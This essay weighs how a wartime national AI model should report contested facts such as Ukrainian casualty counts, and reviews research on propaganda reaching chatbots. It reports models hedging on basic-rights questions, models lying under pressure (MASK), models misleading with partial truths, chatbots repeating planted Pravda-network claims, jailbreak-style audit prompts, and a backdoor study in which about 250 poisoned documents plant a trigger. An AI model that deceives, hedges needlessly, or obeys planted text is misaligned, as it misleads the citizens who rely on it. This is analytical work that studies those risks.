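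A wartime test could instead keep the evidence fixed and swap the armies. The tester would describe a damaged apartment block, two witnesses, a missile fragment and an official denial, first with a Russian battery under suspicion and then with a Ukrainian one. An even-handed model should be equally confident in both cases. It would have to apply the same standard of proof to both armies, but would not have to pretend that they had behaved alike.

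### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that perfect neutrality is impossible. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Staying silent tends to favour whoever is stronger, including in international conflicts. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. Training data and human raters also introduce their own biases. A model that is balanced on average may still give a slanted answer on a particular day.

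They conclude that builders should aim for approximations, and they describe eight. The right-hand column of the table shows how each one applies to a state at war.

| Approximation | How it works | Difficulty in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may turn to an enemy site |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | A question about who invaded gets the length of the front line |
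| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may persuade people anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | People under occupation may need different advice |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leanings | Believers in Kremlin claims hear them again |
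| System transparency | The builder publishes the model's known biases | A ministry must admit its own slant |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different slants coexist | Censorship or habit keeps people to one |

Uniform neutrality suits a national model best, provided it means equal standards and still lets a user in Melitopol get advice that fits her situation. System transparency would be a useful addition. Reflective neutrality would be the worst choice, because the state would repeat the invader's propaganda to the citizens who already believed it.

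Fisher and colleagues also found models hedging on questions that, in their view, deserved a plain answer. They had adapted the questions from statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave a plain answer 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But training a model to be cautious about abortion or gun control can evidently make it cautious about basic rights too, and a similar habit could make a model hedge about the invasion.

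### The Red Cross and access to both sides

Under a principle it adopted in 1965, the Red Cross may not take sides in hostilities or join political controversies, so that it can keep everyone's trust. Its delegates can visit prisoners only if the army holding them agrees, and an army they had publicly denounced would be less likely to let them in.

This policy has sometimes had terrible consequences. In October 1942 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which already had reports of the mass murder of Jews, decided against a public appeal. It has since acknowledged that silence as a failure. Neutrality also does not guarantee access. Russia has kept the Committee away from many Ukrainian prisoners in the present war.

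Siaivo can answer questions without Moscow's permission. The Kremlin can block the app whatever its tone, though someone in occupied territory could still run a small downloaded copy offline on a laptop. Siaivo does need its users' trust, and most Ukrainians would not trust a model whose answers avoided saying who invaded them. The Red Cross's reasoning is a better argument for neutrality in a narrower tool, such as a chatbot that helps families in both countries search for missing soldiers.

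### False balance

Newspapers learned from their coverage of climate change that treating unequal claims equally is harmful. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles that four leading American newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, long after most climate scientists had accepted the human contribution.

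Readers may be misled even when they have the correct numbers. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling the issues on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. A chatbot that ends every answer with "Russia disputes this" could have a similar effect.

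An aggressor can exploit even-handedness by inventing a second side. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine in July 2014 with 298 people on board. Days later the Russian defence ministry pointed to a Ukrainian fighter jet near the airliner. In 2015 the Russian state company that makes Buk anti-aircraft missiles said a Buk had destroyed the plane but had come from an area under Ukrainian control. These accounts contradict each other, so a model that gave "the Russian version" equal space would first have to choose one. In 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk fired from separatist-held territory had destroyed the plane, and convicted three men.

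Repetition can hide a claim's lack of evidence. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in bulk, can make it look as if thousands of sources support one unsupported claim. If a builder measures balance by counting pages, the model will favor the side that publishes most.

### Due weight

Wikipedia's editors have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Their neutral point of view policy requires due weight, which means covering each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources rather than giving all views equal space. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view does not matter. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention in a general article.

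For MH17, due weight would mean explaining the court's finding and its evidence, then briefly reporting Russia's denials as denials. A claim would gain no weight from being repeated a million times on one propaganda network. The Russian government does not regard this approach as neutral, and in 2022 a Russian court fined Wikipedia's parent foundation for refusing to remove material about the invasion.

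Due weight also allows a model to criticise both armies without suggesting that they are equally bad. UN monitors have interviewed prisoners of war from both sides. The great majority of the Ukrainians described torture, often throughout their captivity. About half of the Russians described torture or other ill-treatment, mostly soon after capture and before they reached official camps. An even-handed model would report both findings and the difference between them, whereas a pro-Ukrainian model might leave out the second finding and a falsely balanced one might say only that both sides torture prisoners.

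But someone has to decide which sources are reliable. If the ministry trusted Ukrainian sources and distrusted Russian ones, it would still be taking the country's side, and it would exclude Meduza, the independent Russian outlet, while admitting Kyiv's unverified counts of Russian dead. Choosing sources by popularity would again favor the mass publishers. The defensible test is a source's record, including how it obtains its information, whether it corrects mistakes and how often independent evidence has confirmed its reports.

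By then the model is judging evidence rather than balancing two sides, and a source's nationality matters only as a possible reason for bias. Due weight is still a shortcut, because it relies on other people having already examined the evidence, and on the morning after a missile strike they have not. They can also all make the same mistake, as many respected newspapers did in 2002 and 2003 about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A model that could assess the satellite images and witness accounts directly would not have to wait for the newspapers to correct themselves.

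Even-handedness still matters where people disagree about values rather than facts. Satellite images can help establish who fired a missile, but they cannot settle whether Ukraine should accept a ceasefire that leaves Mariupol under Russian control. On that question, a public model should explain the main positions in terms their supporters would accept and leave the choice to Ukrainians.

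## The case for a model that follows the evidence, whichever side it helps

Nobody has published a complete count of Ukraine's dead soldiers, but there is a correct number, and some estimates are closer to it than others. A model that follows the evidence would give the best-supported estimate and how uncertain that estimate is, even if the answer embarrassed the ministry that built it. It would also point out when one side's claim had little evidence, without adding an opposing claim for balance.

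*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was an early and detailed attempt to turn this idea into a standard that outsiders could check. Most of the team worked at Oxford University, and the paper came out a year before ChatGPT.

### Truthful and honest systems

They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
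- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is truthful if its beliefs are true, but it can be badly wrong if they are false. Suppose Siaivo's builders removed every independent estimate of Ukrainian losses from its training text and left only the president's figures. The model would give the official number and believe it, as far as a model believes anything. Evans and colleagues call a similar problem "strategic delusion", and it is one reason they would judge a system by whether its statements are true. Another is that in 2021 nobody had a reliable way to find out what a model believed.

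The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, is a rough test of whether a model says what it believes. It asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by casting it as press officer for a company with something to hide. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many lied under pressure. A ministry's hidden instructions could apply the same kind of pressure. The test would detect the lie if a ministry ordered a well-informed model to give a false death toll, but not if the model believed the false figure because the ministry had kept the others out of its training text.

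### Negligent falsehoods

No AI system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should at least avoid negligent falsehoods. These are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where a system could feasibly have recognised this.

To check a statement, evaluators first judge how likely it is to be false, using everything now known, including evidence that emerged after the model answered. They then judge, perhaps by comparing the answer with those of similar systems, whether the model could have given a more accurate one at the time. They consider the model's confidence but not the builder's motive. A claim with a 60% chance of being true can still be unacceptable if the model presents it as certain.

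Builders are also responsible for information they should have given the system but didn't. The ministry therefore could not censor the training text and then use the excuse that its model had never seen the independent estimates.

Evans and colleagues accept that a model could meet their standard of truthfulness by refusing every question about the war, since it would never state a falsehood. The standard almost never requires a system to reveal anything, and it does not directly forbid misleading people with true statements. They would like systems to avoid that too, but they think a rule against it would be too vague to enforce. They suggest that users instead ask follow-up questions, such as whether an independent expert would call the last answer misleading. A model that had misled the user would then have to admit it, lie, or refuse and look suspicious. This might work for a journalist,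 but a fourteen-year-old doing homework in Mriia, the state school app, is unlikely to ask such questions.

### Four ways to keep something from a citizen

Wartime arguments about candour often treat four different acts as one. Suppose a Ukrainian assault fails after a promising first day, and a resident of Kharkiv asks a model about it. The model could lie and say the assault succeeded. It could mislead with selected facts, naming the two villages that Ukrainian troops captured but leaving out that they lost both by the weekend. It could withhold the information openly, saying that it does not discuss recent operations. Or it could withhold the information without saying so, by listing the month's other battles and skipping this one.

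After an open refusal, the resident knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. If the model omits something without saying so, the resident gets no such warning, and there is no false sentence for anyone to check. Such an omission isn't always deceptive, because nobody expects a model to mention every skirmish. But a person who asks for the month's main battles will assume the list is complete, so leaving one out would mislead them.

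Officials may be tempted to mislead by selecting true facts because they can defend each sentence. Todd Rogers and colleagues found in "Artful Paltering" (2017) that people who mislead with true statements judge this less harshly than the people they mislead do. In "Machine Bullshit" (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues found that training language models on human ratings made them more likely to mislead with partial truths. A builder who checks only for false sentences will therefore miss much of a model's misleading output.

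President Zelensky gave a good example of open withholding in July 2026, when he spoke to Fox News about soldiers missing in action. "I don't want to be very open about it," he said, because Russia would learn about the state of Ukraine's army (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russian losses KIA 14 times higher than Ukraine's, Zelensky says*). Viewers did not get the number, but they got a reason for its absence that they could judge for themselves.

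### Lying to enemies and lying to citizens

The philosopher Sissela Bok published *Lying* in 1978, a few years after Vietnam and Watergate. She argues that lies, unlike true statements, need a justification. In her view, anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against the lie, and finally ask whether they could defend it in public to reasonable people, including those they would deceive.

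Bok thinks that when it is right to resist an attack by force, it can also be right to lie to the enemy. An enemy general, for example, has joined an open war and expects deception. She still worries that such lies also reach bystanders, and that governments are too quick to see others as enemies.

In the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officials talked openly about an offensive in Kherson, in the south. Ukraine did attack there, but in September its army also broke through in Kharkiv region, in the north-east, where Russia had left its lines thin. The officials' statements probably misled Ukrainian newspaper readers as well as Russian commanders. Most of those readers would surely have agreed to the ruse beforehand, and it was over within weeks.

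Even then, a public model would not have needed to join in, because it could have declined to predict where the army would attack. A falsehood that engineers train into a model also outlasts the operation it was meant to protect, and people who download a copy may keep it for years.

Bok is much stricter about lies for the public good. Lyndon Johnson campaigned in 1964 as the candidate of peace while his advisers were planning to escalate the war in Vietnam, so voters had no real choice about the war. She concludes that a democracy can justify only deceptive practices that its people can debate openly and accept in advance, such as unmarked police cars.

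If Ukraine's parliament passed a law allowing Siaivo to lie about the death toll, nobody who knew about the law would believe the number. A law allowing Siaivo to withhold the death toll, however, would still work after everyone had read it. Like lies, misleading selection of facts and unannounced silence work only if citizens don't know about them. A ministry could withhold information openly by publishing a list of subjects that its model avoids and having the model mention the list when it is relevant.

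Bok also excuses some lies in a crisis, such as telling a killer at the door that the fugitive he is looking for isn't there. But the person telling that lie must act within seconds and may have no safe way to refuse to answer. A ministry has months to train a model and can always have it decline.

The general and the citizen also have different relationships with the government that deceives them. The general has scouts, satellites and a staff whose job is to doubt what Kyiv says. A Ukrainian citizen helps give the government its authority, pays taxes to it and may have a son in its army. If the government uses its model to mislead her about the war, she can no longer judge what it is doing in her name.

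### How many Ukrainian soldiers have died?

Kyiv said little about its losses for the first two years of the full-scale war. In February 2024, Zelensky put the number of dead at 31,000. He raised it to about 43,000 that December (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Zelensky reveals that 43,000 Ukrainian military personnel have been killed in war*, 2024) and to 55,000 in February 2026. In the Fox News interview in July, he said around 50,000.

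A running total of deaths cannot fall, so at least one of the last two figures is wrong, very loosely rounded or a count of something different. Yuzhny Federalny, a Russian regional news site, ran a story about the contradiction, which was real. In February, Zelensky had specified that the 55,000 were soldiers killed "officially, on the battlefield", and that many more were missing, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers have died in the full-scale war* (2026).

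Independent figures are much higher. UALosses, an anonymous project, collects the names of Ukrainian casualties from public records. In August 2026 the data journalist Roman Mohuczy, in *Mapping the war*, cleaned its list and found 81,734 people recorded as dead and 92,576 as missing. If 50,000 were the full toll, nearly two in five of the recorded deaths would have to be wrong. Differences in definition could explain part of the gap, since the list includes soldiers who died in hospital.

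Some of the people listed as missing may be deserters or civilians, or may have later turned up alive, and the list contains almost no deaths from 2026. Mohuczy checked 384 random entries by hand, enough to estimate the share of bad entries to within about five percentage points, but his article does not give the share he found.

*Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the main outside estimate. It puts Ukrainian military deaths at 125,000 to 150,000 between February 2022 and June 2026. This would fit the UALosses list if about half to three quarters of the missing were dead, or somewhat fewer once the deaths from 2026 are added.

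If a citizen asked how many Ukrainian soldiers had died, a model that took the country's side might answer:

> According to President Zelensky, about 50,000 Ukrainian soldiers have given their lives for their country. Russia has lost around 700,000, fourteen times as many.

A model that was even-handed in the simplest sense might answer:

Ukraine's president gives a figure of about 50,000, while Russia's military gives much higher ones. A think tank in Washington estimates 125,000 to 150,000. Both governments have reasons to distort the numbers.

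A model that followed the evidence might answer:

> The death toll is probably more than 100,000, although nobody has published a complete count. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates 125,000 to 150,000 deaths up to June 2026. An anonymous project lists the names of more than 80,000 dead and over 90,000 missing, many of whom are probably dead. The government disputes that list. President Zelensky's July figure of about 50,000 leaves out the missing.

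The patriotic answer misleads by omission, and its second sentence may well be a negligent falsehood. The 700,000 figure is Zelensky's own estimate, which the model presents as fact. CSIS estimates 400,000 to 450,000 Russian deaths, roughly three times the number of Ukrainian deaths. Journalists had confirmed 242,747 Russian deaths by name as of late August, according to Kyiv Independent's *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026), though they believe the real total is much higher.

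Every sentence in the even-handed answer is true, but a reader would have little idea which number to believe. An even-handed model that weighed its sources by their track records would do better, and its answer would be close to the evidence-based one.

The ministry would like the evidence-based answer least. That answer could be wrong, but it shows the citizen where each number comes from and what might change it. The same model would have to tell a Russian user that Moscow's last confirmed total, just over 6,000 in January 2023 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is far too low.

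A higher casualty figure is not always more accurate. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, Russian Telegram channels claimed that a Ukrainian website had counted nearly 88,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed and wounded since June. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, said Russian propagandists had faked the site. A model that distrusted Kyiv on principle might have repeated the number.

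### Unsettled facts

One serious objection is that nobody can follow the evidence during the fighting, because it arrives late and keeps changing. On 6 September 2023 a missile hit a market in Kostiantynivka, in Donetsk region, and killed at least 15 people. Zelensky blamed Russia the same day. Twelve days later The New York Times used missile fragments, satellite images and witness accounts to conclude that a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably hit the market. Ukraine's security service maintained that the missile was Russian.

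On the first evening, a careful model would have reported the deaths and Zelensky's accusation, and said that nobody had independently confirmed who fired the missile. By the end of the month, it should have said that the missile was probably Ukrainian and that Ukraine disputed this. Neither answer would have been negligent at the time, but giving the first one today would be. The objection is therefore a good reason for a model to state its confidence, date its information and look up recent reports, but not to fall back on its government's first account.

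Models need training to admit what they don't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because most tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. But Evans and colleagues warn that people could learn to ignore constant caveats, as they ignore terms of service, so a model should save them for unusually uncertain claims.

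The objection has more force when one army controls the place where the evidence is. Russia holds Mariupol, and outside investigators could not go in to count the dead from the 2022 siege. Human Rights Watch and two partner organisations instead counted graves in satellite images, photographs and videos. In 2024 they estimated at least 8,000 deaths above the peacetime rate, while Ukrainian officials had spoken of more than 20,000. A truthful model can give the lower figure as a minimum and explain why nobody has a better one, but it cannot recover the evidence that Russian forces have bulldozed.

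Independent analysts make mistakes too. Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026) found that a multiplier used to estimate current Russian losses had become badly distorted. Since late 2024, Russian courts had been declaring large numbers of missing soldiers dead, which added many entries to the legal databases behind the estimates. A model that treated every foreign estimate as neutral would have repeated the error, which in this case helped Ukraine.

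### Who decides what the evidence is

Someone still has to choose the sources a model trusts and approve its training examples, and could abuse that power. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint friendly judges to a body that certifies truthful models. Later judges might treat the earlier rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems the same body had approved, so an early political decision would remain in force long after the officials who made it had left.

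In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a legal duty to tell the truth for providers of language models. They wanted open, democratic processes to guide what models treat as true, but in a war the state that enforces the duty may also have the most to hide.

Ukraine has already shown how this could happen. In March 2024 the authorities blocked the UALosses website under martial law and accused it of spreading false information, according to Mohuczy. Euromaidan Press' *Afraid to show their society* (2026) reported that Russia similarly blocked a Ukrainian database of named Russian casualties in February 2026. Kyiv has some grounds for suspicion, since UALosses is anonymous and Russia fabricates casualty counts. But people can check the names against obituaries and public records, and a ban makes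 that harder.

Evans and colleagues suggest that models should be free to state unpopular views with suitable caveats, and that evaluators should be ready to reverse earlier rulings when new evidence appears. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, which would be harder for one government to control than a single body, although each extra body is another that somebody might capture. For Siaivo, at least one evaluator should be outside the ministry's control, and preferably outside Ukraine.

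The other two policies also need judges to decide what helps the country or which views deserve a hearing. An advantage of following the evidence is that outsiders can show when the judges are wrong, as long as the judges publish their sources and reasons.

People have done this successfully for a war at least as bitter. During and after the Bosnian war of 1992–95, officials and journalists often gave a death toll of 200,000 or more. Mirsad Tokača's Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo spent years collecting the names of the dead, and in 2007 it presented a list of about 97,000. Foreign experts examined the database and judged it broadly reliable. Some Bosniaks accused Tokača of belittling their suffering. But his list also showed that Bosniaks made up about two thirds of the dead and more than four fifths of the civilians killed, and the Bosniaks' opponents could no longer dismiss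 that as wartime exaggeration.

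## Whether text planted by an enemy changes what models say

Danylo Tsvok said that the enemy was poisoning the models on the market, and researchers have tested parts of that claim. It gives Ukraine a reason to want a model whose sources it controls only if Russia can change how ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions about the war by publishing enough text.

Planted text can reach a user through a model's training or through web search. Most of the published evidence concerns web search, although people often cite it as proof of corrupted training data.

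### The Pravda network

Much of the argument is about Portal Kombat, a network of 193 websites exposed in February 2024 by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. VIGINUM (2024) linked sites to one another by a shared server in Russia, matching page code and design, and similar articles defending the "special military operation". According to the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the network carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns until the day after the full-scale invasion. It then turned to occupied parts of Ukraine, and later to Western countries that supported Kyiv.

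VIGINUM traced the operation to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). DFRLab is the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Researchers now usually call the sites the Pravda network, because many of their addresses contain the Russian word for "truth". Almost everything the sites publish is copied or translated from Russian state media, officials and pro-war Telegram channels.

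The operation continued after the French report exposed it. Within weeks, EDMO (2024), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that it had expanded in the EU. A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) listed content in Welsh, Basque and Catalan, and sites aimed at Taiwan and Japan. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted nearly 300 active sites in 2026.

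The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. The project found that a sample of the sites published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and scaled this up to a year. It thought the estimate was too low because the sample left out some of the most active sites, though in its announcement it claimed only "at least 3 million". NewsGuard later put the total for 2025 at 6.3 million.

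### Evidence about intent

Few people seem to read the network's sites and posts. One of its main English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Its Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers, and its X accounts had an average of 23.

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the Pravda network's content was intended for machines, because the network is huge and its sites are awkward for people to use. Moody quotes this reasoning in *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. The project called the tactic LLM grooming, meaning the mass publication of propaganda so that language models will take it in through training or web search.

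The low readership is well documented, but it has other possible explanations. TigerWeb may be paid by the article, which would give it little reason to care about readers. DFRLab points out that the sites also help sanctioned outlets get around EU restrictions. A reader who cannot open RT can read the same text on a Pravda page. The network launched its war coverage in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can hardly have been its original target, though its operators may have started targeting them later.

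Some Russian propagandists want to change what AI models say. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs fake news sites, told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But nobody has shown that Dougan runs the Pravda network. Ukrainian media have also reported leaked plans by a Kremlin-linked organisation to build fake websites for training AI, but these plans do not show what TigerWeb intended. Contracts or messages from inside the company would be much better evidence.

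Whether someone meant a page to mislead models matters for sanctions and diplomacy. It matters less to developers, because a page that makes a model's answers worse does so either way.

### Three audits from 2025

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested the same idea and found that chatbots did so 5% of the time. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined how often chatbots cited Russian state sources.

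| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok | 15 false claims, each put in three ways (450 answers) | English in the published examples | 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% rebutted it, 18.2% gave no real answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions, each put eight times to each chatbot (416 answers) | English | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to a Pravda site |
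| Maristany de las Casas | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | About 300 neutral, biased or malicious questions | English, Spanish, French, German, Italian | 18% cited content attributed to the Russian state |

The ISD rate counts citations of Russian state sources, not false answers. A chatbot asked what Russia wants from peace talks could reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry, and according to ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025), peace talks were among the topics most likely to bring up such sources. Desmarais's *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reported the rate as propaganda appearing in one in five answers, which a count of citations can't support. A link to RT can still do harm if the user follows it.

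### How the questions change the answers

NewsGuard tested the chatbots on each claim in three ways. It asked whether the claim was true ("innocent"), asked a question that assumed it was true ("leading"), and tried to make the chatbot produce the falsehood ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The published total combines the results of all three.

A chatbot can be misused to write a fake news story even if planted text has not changed what it would tell anyone else. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harder prompts on the grounds that real users bring assumptions and agendas, and that propagandists use chatbots. This is a fair reason to test for misuse, but the innocent prompts are the most informative about poisoning, and NewsGuard did not report their results separately in March 2025.

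In the ISD study, the share of answers containing Russian state content varied with the wording of the question, from about 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, according to dev.ua. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of questions asked.

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, and some answers to two of these linked to Pravda sites. Another of the five was about Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which Ukraine had not banned and which was never available there. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, in many cases citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. None of their 32 answers linked to a Pravda site.

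Timing may also explain part of this difference. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, more than six weeks after NewsGuard had published its rebuttal of the Truth Social story, so a chatbot searching the web could find it. NewsGuard tests claims while they are still spreading, when a search may find only the claims themselves.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects that few reliable pages cover, which leave models to rely on poor sources. Three of their questions concerned famous claims that journalists had debunked many times, such as the claim that American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. No answer to these three questions linked to a Pravda site. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to five narrower questions, including whether the Pentagon supervised 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia.

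This supports the explanation, but less strongly than 416 independent answers would, because each chatbot got each question eight times and usually gave much the same reply. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, so the pattern depends heavily on how one product searched the web for four questions.

Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a link to the Pravda network to do so. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. It may have picked up the claims elsewhere or made them up, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out invention. Similarly, about 151 of the 450 answers in NewsGuard's test repeated a falsehood, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda article containing one. Two of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested do not cite sources, which accounts for some of the difference.

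Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a propaganda site is most useful to its owner where nobody else has written anything. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda sites copy everything. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without looking for them, because it republishes obscure stories, such as the one about Armenia, that have no competing coverage.

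NewsGuard gives much the same account of how chatbots go wrong. In June 2025, it attributed the errors to reliable coverage being scarce or appearing later than the false claims (NewsGuard, 2025). The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem, and whether the Pravda network or the shortage of reliable pages is more to blame. The second question matters in practice because a ministry can publish reliable pages in Ukrainian much faster than it can train a model.

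### Later rounds and current models

NewsGuard's regular tests cover false claims in the news generally, so they are of little use for judging the Pravda network in particular. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate at which chatbots gave false information at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that during that year companies had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. These changes made chatbots more useful but also gave them more chances to repeat false claims.

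The averages combine products with very different results. In the August 2025 round, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Inflection's chatbot 57%, according to The Decoder. The averages also vary from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that failures, which here include non-answers, fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, and the choice of claims probably explains most of the drop. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false answers at a little over 28% by January 2026.

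The broadest recent test of state propaganda is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In mid-July they asked the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude two questions in English about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

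The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots left falsehoods completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

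The NPR result makes the 33% figure a poor guide to how chatbots would now answer a sincere question in English. It does not prove that chatbots have improved since March 2025, because the test used newer claims, fewer chatbots and no malign prompts, and any of these could have raised the score.

A smaller test gave contrary results. In late April, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*) found that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to innocent or leading prompts and in two of ten answers to malign ones. Claude had been NewsGuard's best performer in seven earlier audits. One answer cited a Slovak-branded Pravda site and confirmed the false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while crossing the river Tisza to escape the draft. Ukrainian officials had reported 70 deaths in four years along all the country's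 borders.

Three bad answers out of 20 are too few to establish a trend, but the citations show that the network's material can still reach models' answers. Critical reporting on the network may have contributed to this. Marc Faddoul, who directs the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that press coverage of the Pravda sites could push them up search rankings.

Results vary by language, which tests in English alone miss. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods in July 2026. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. In a smaller study by Policy Genome, described by Euronews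 (2026), six chatbots' answers to seven questions about the war also varied with the language. One question was whether the Bucha massacre was staged.

These differences can arise without anyone targeting AI. Russian and Chinese state media already dominate much of the publishing in those languages. Waight and colleagues' *Nature* study of state-coordinated media, which NPR mentions, found the same kind of slant in favour of governments that restrict the press.

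### Planted text in training data

There is much less evidence about training, because most companies do not publish their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion pages. Even if a single release held all 40,000 articles, they would make up 0.002% of it, spread across hundreds of subjects. Model builders also discard most of what they download, so a page in the archive may never be used to train a model.

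DFRLab looked for signs that propaganda had entered models' training data. When it gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

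A model can memorise an article without accepting its claims. It can recite a speech by Stalin, for example, and then explain accurately what was false in it. The test also could not cover the Pravda network properly, since Llama's training text ended in December 2023 and most Pravda articles came later. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has "already" compromised training data is true in the narrow sense that one model had memorised some of it. Nobody has yet shown that Pravda pages in a training collection changed a model's answers about the war.

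### How much planted text is enough?

Laboratory experiments show that a small amount of planted text can change what a model says. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents. These were designed to make a model respond with gibberish when a user's message contained a particular rare phrase. About 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the model, even though the largest was trained on some twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

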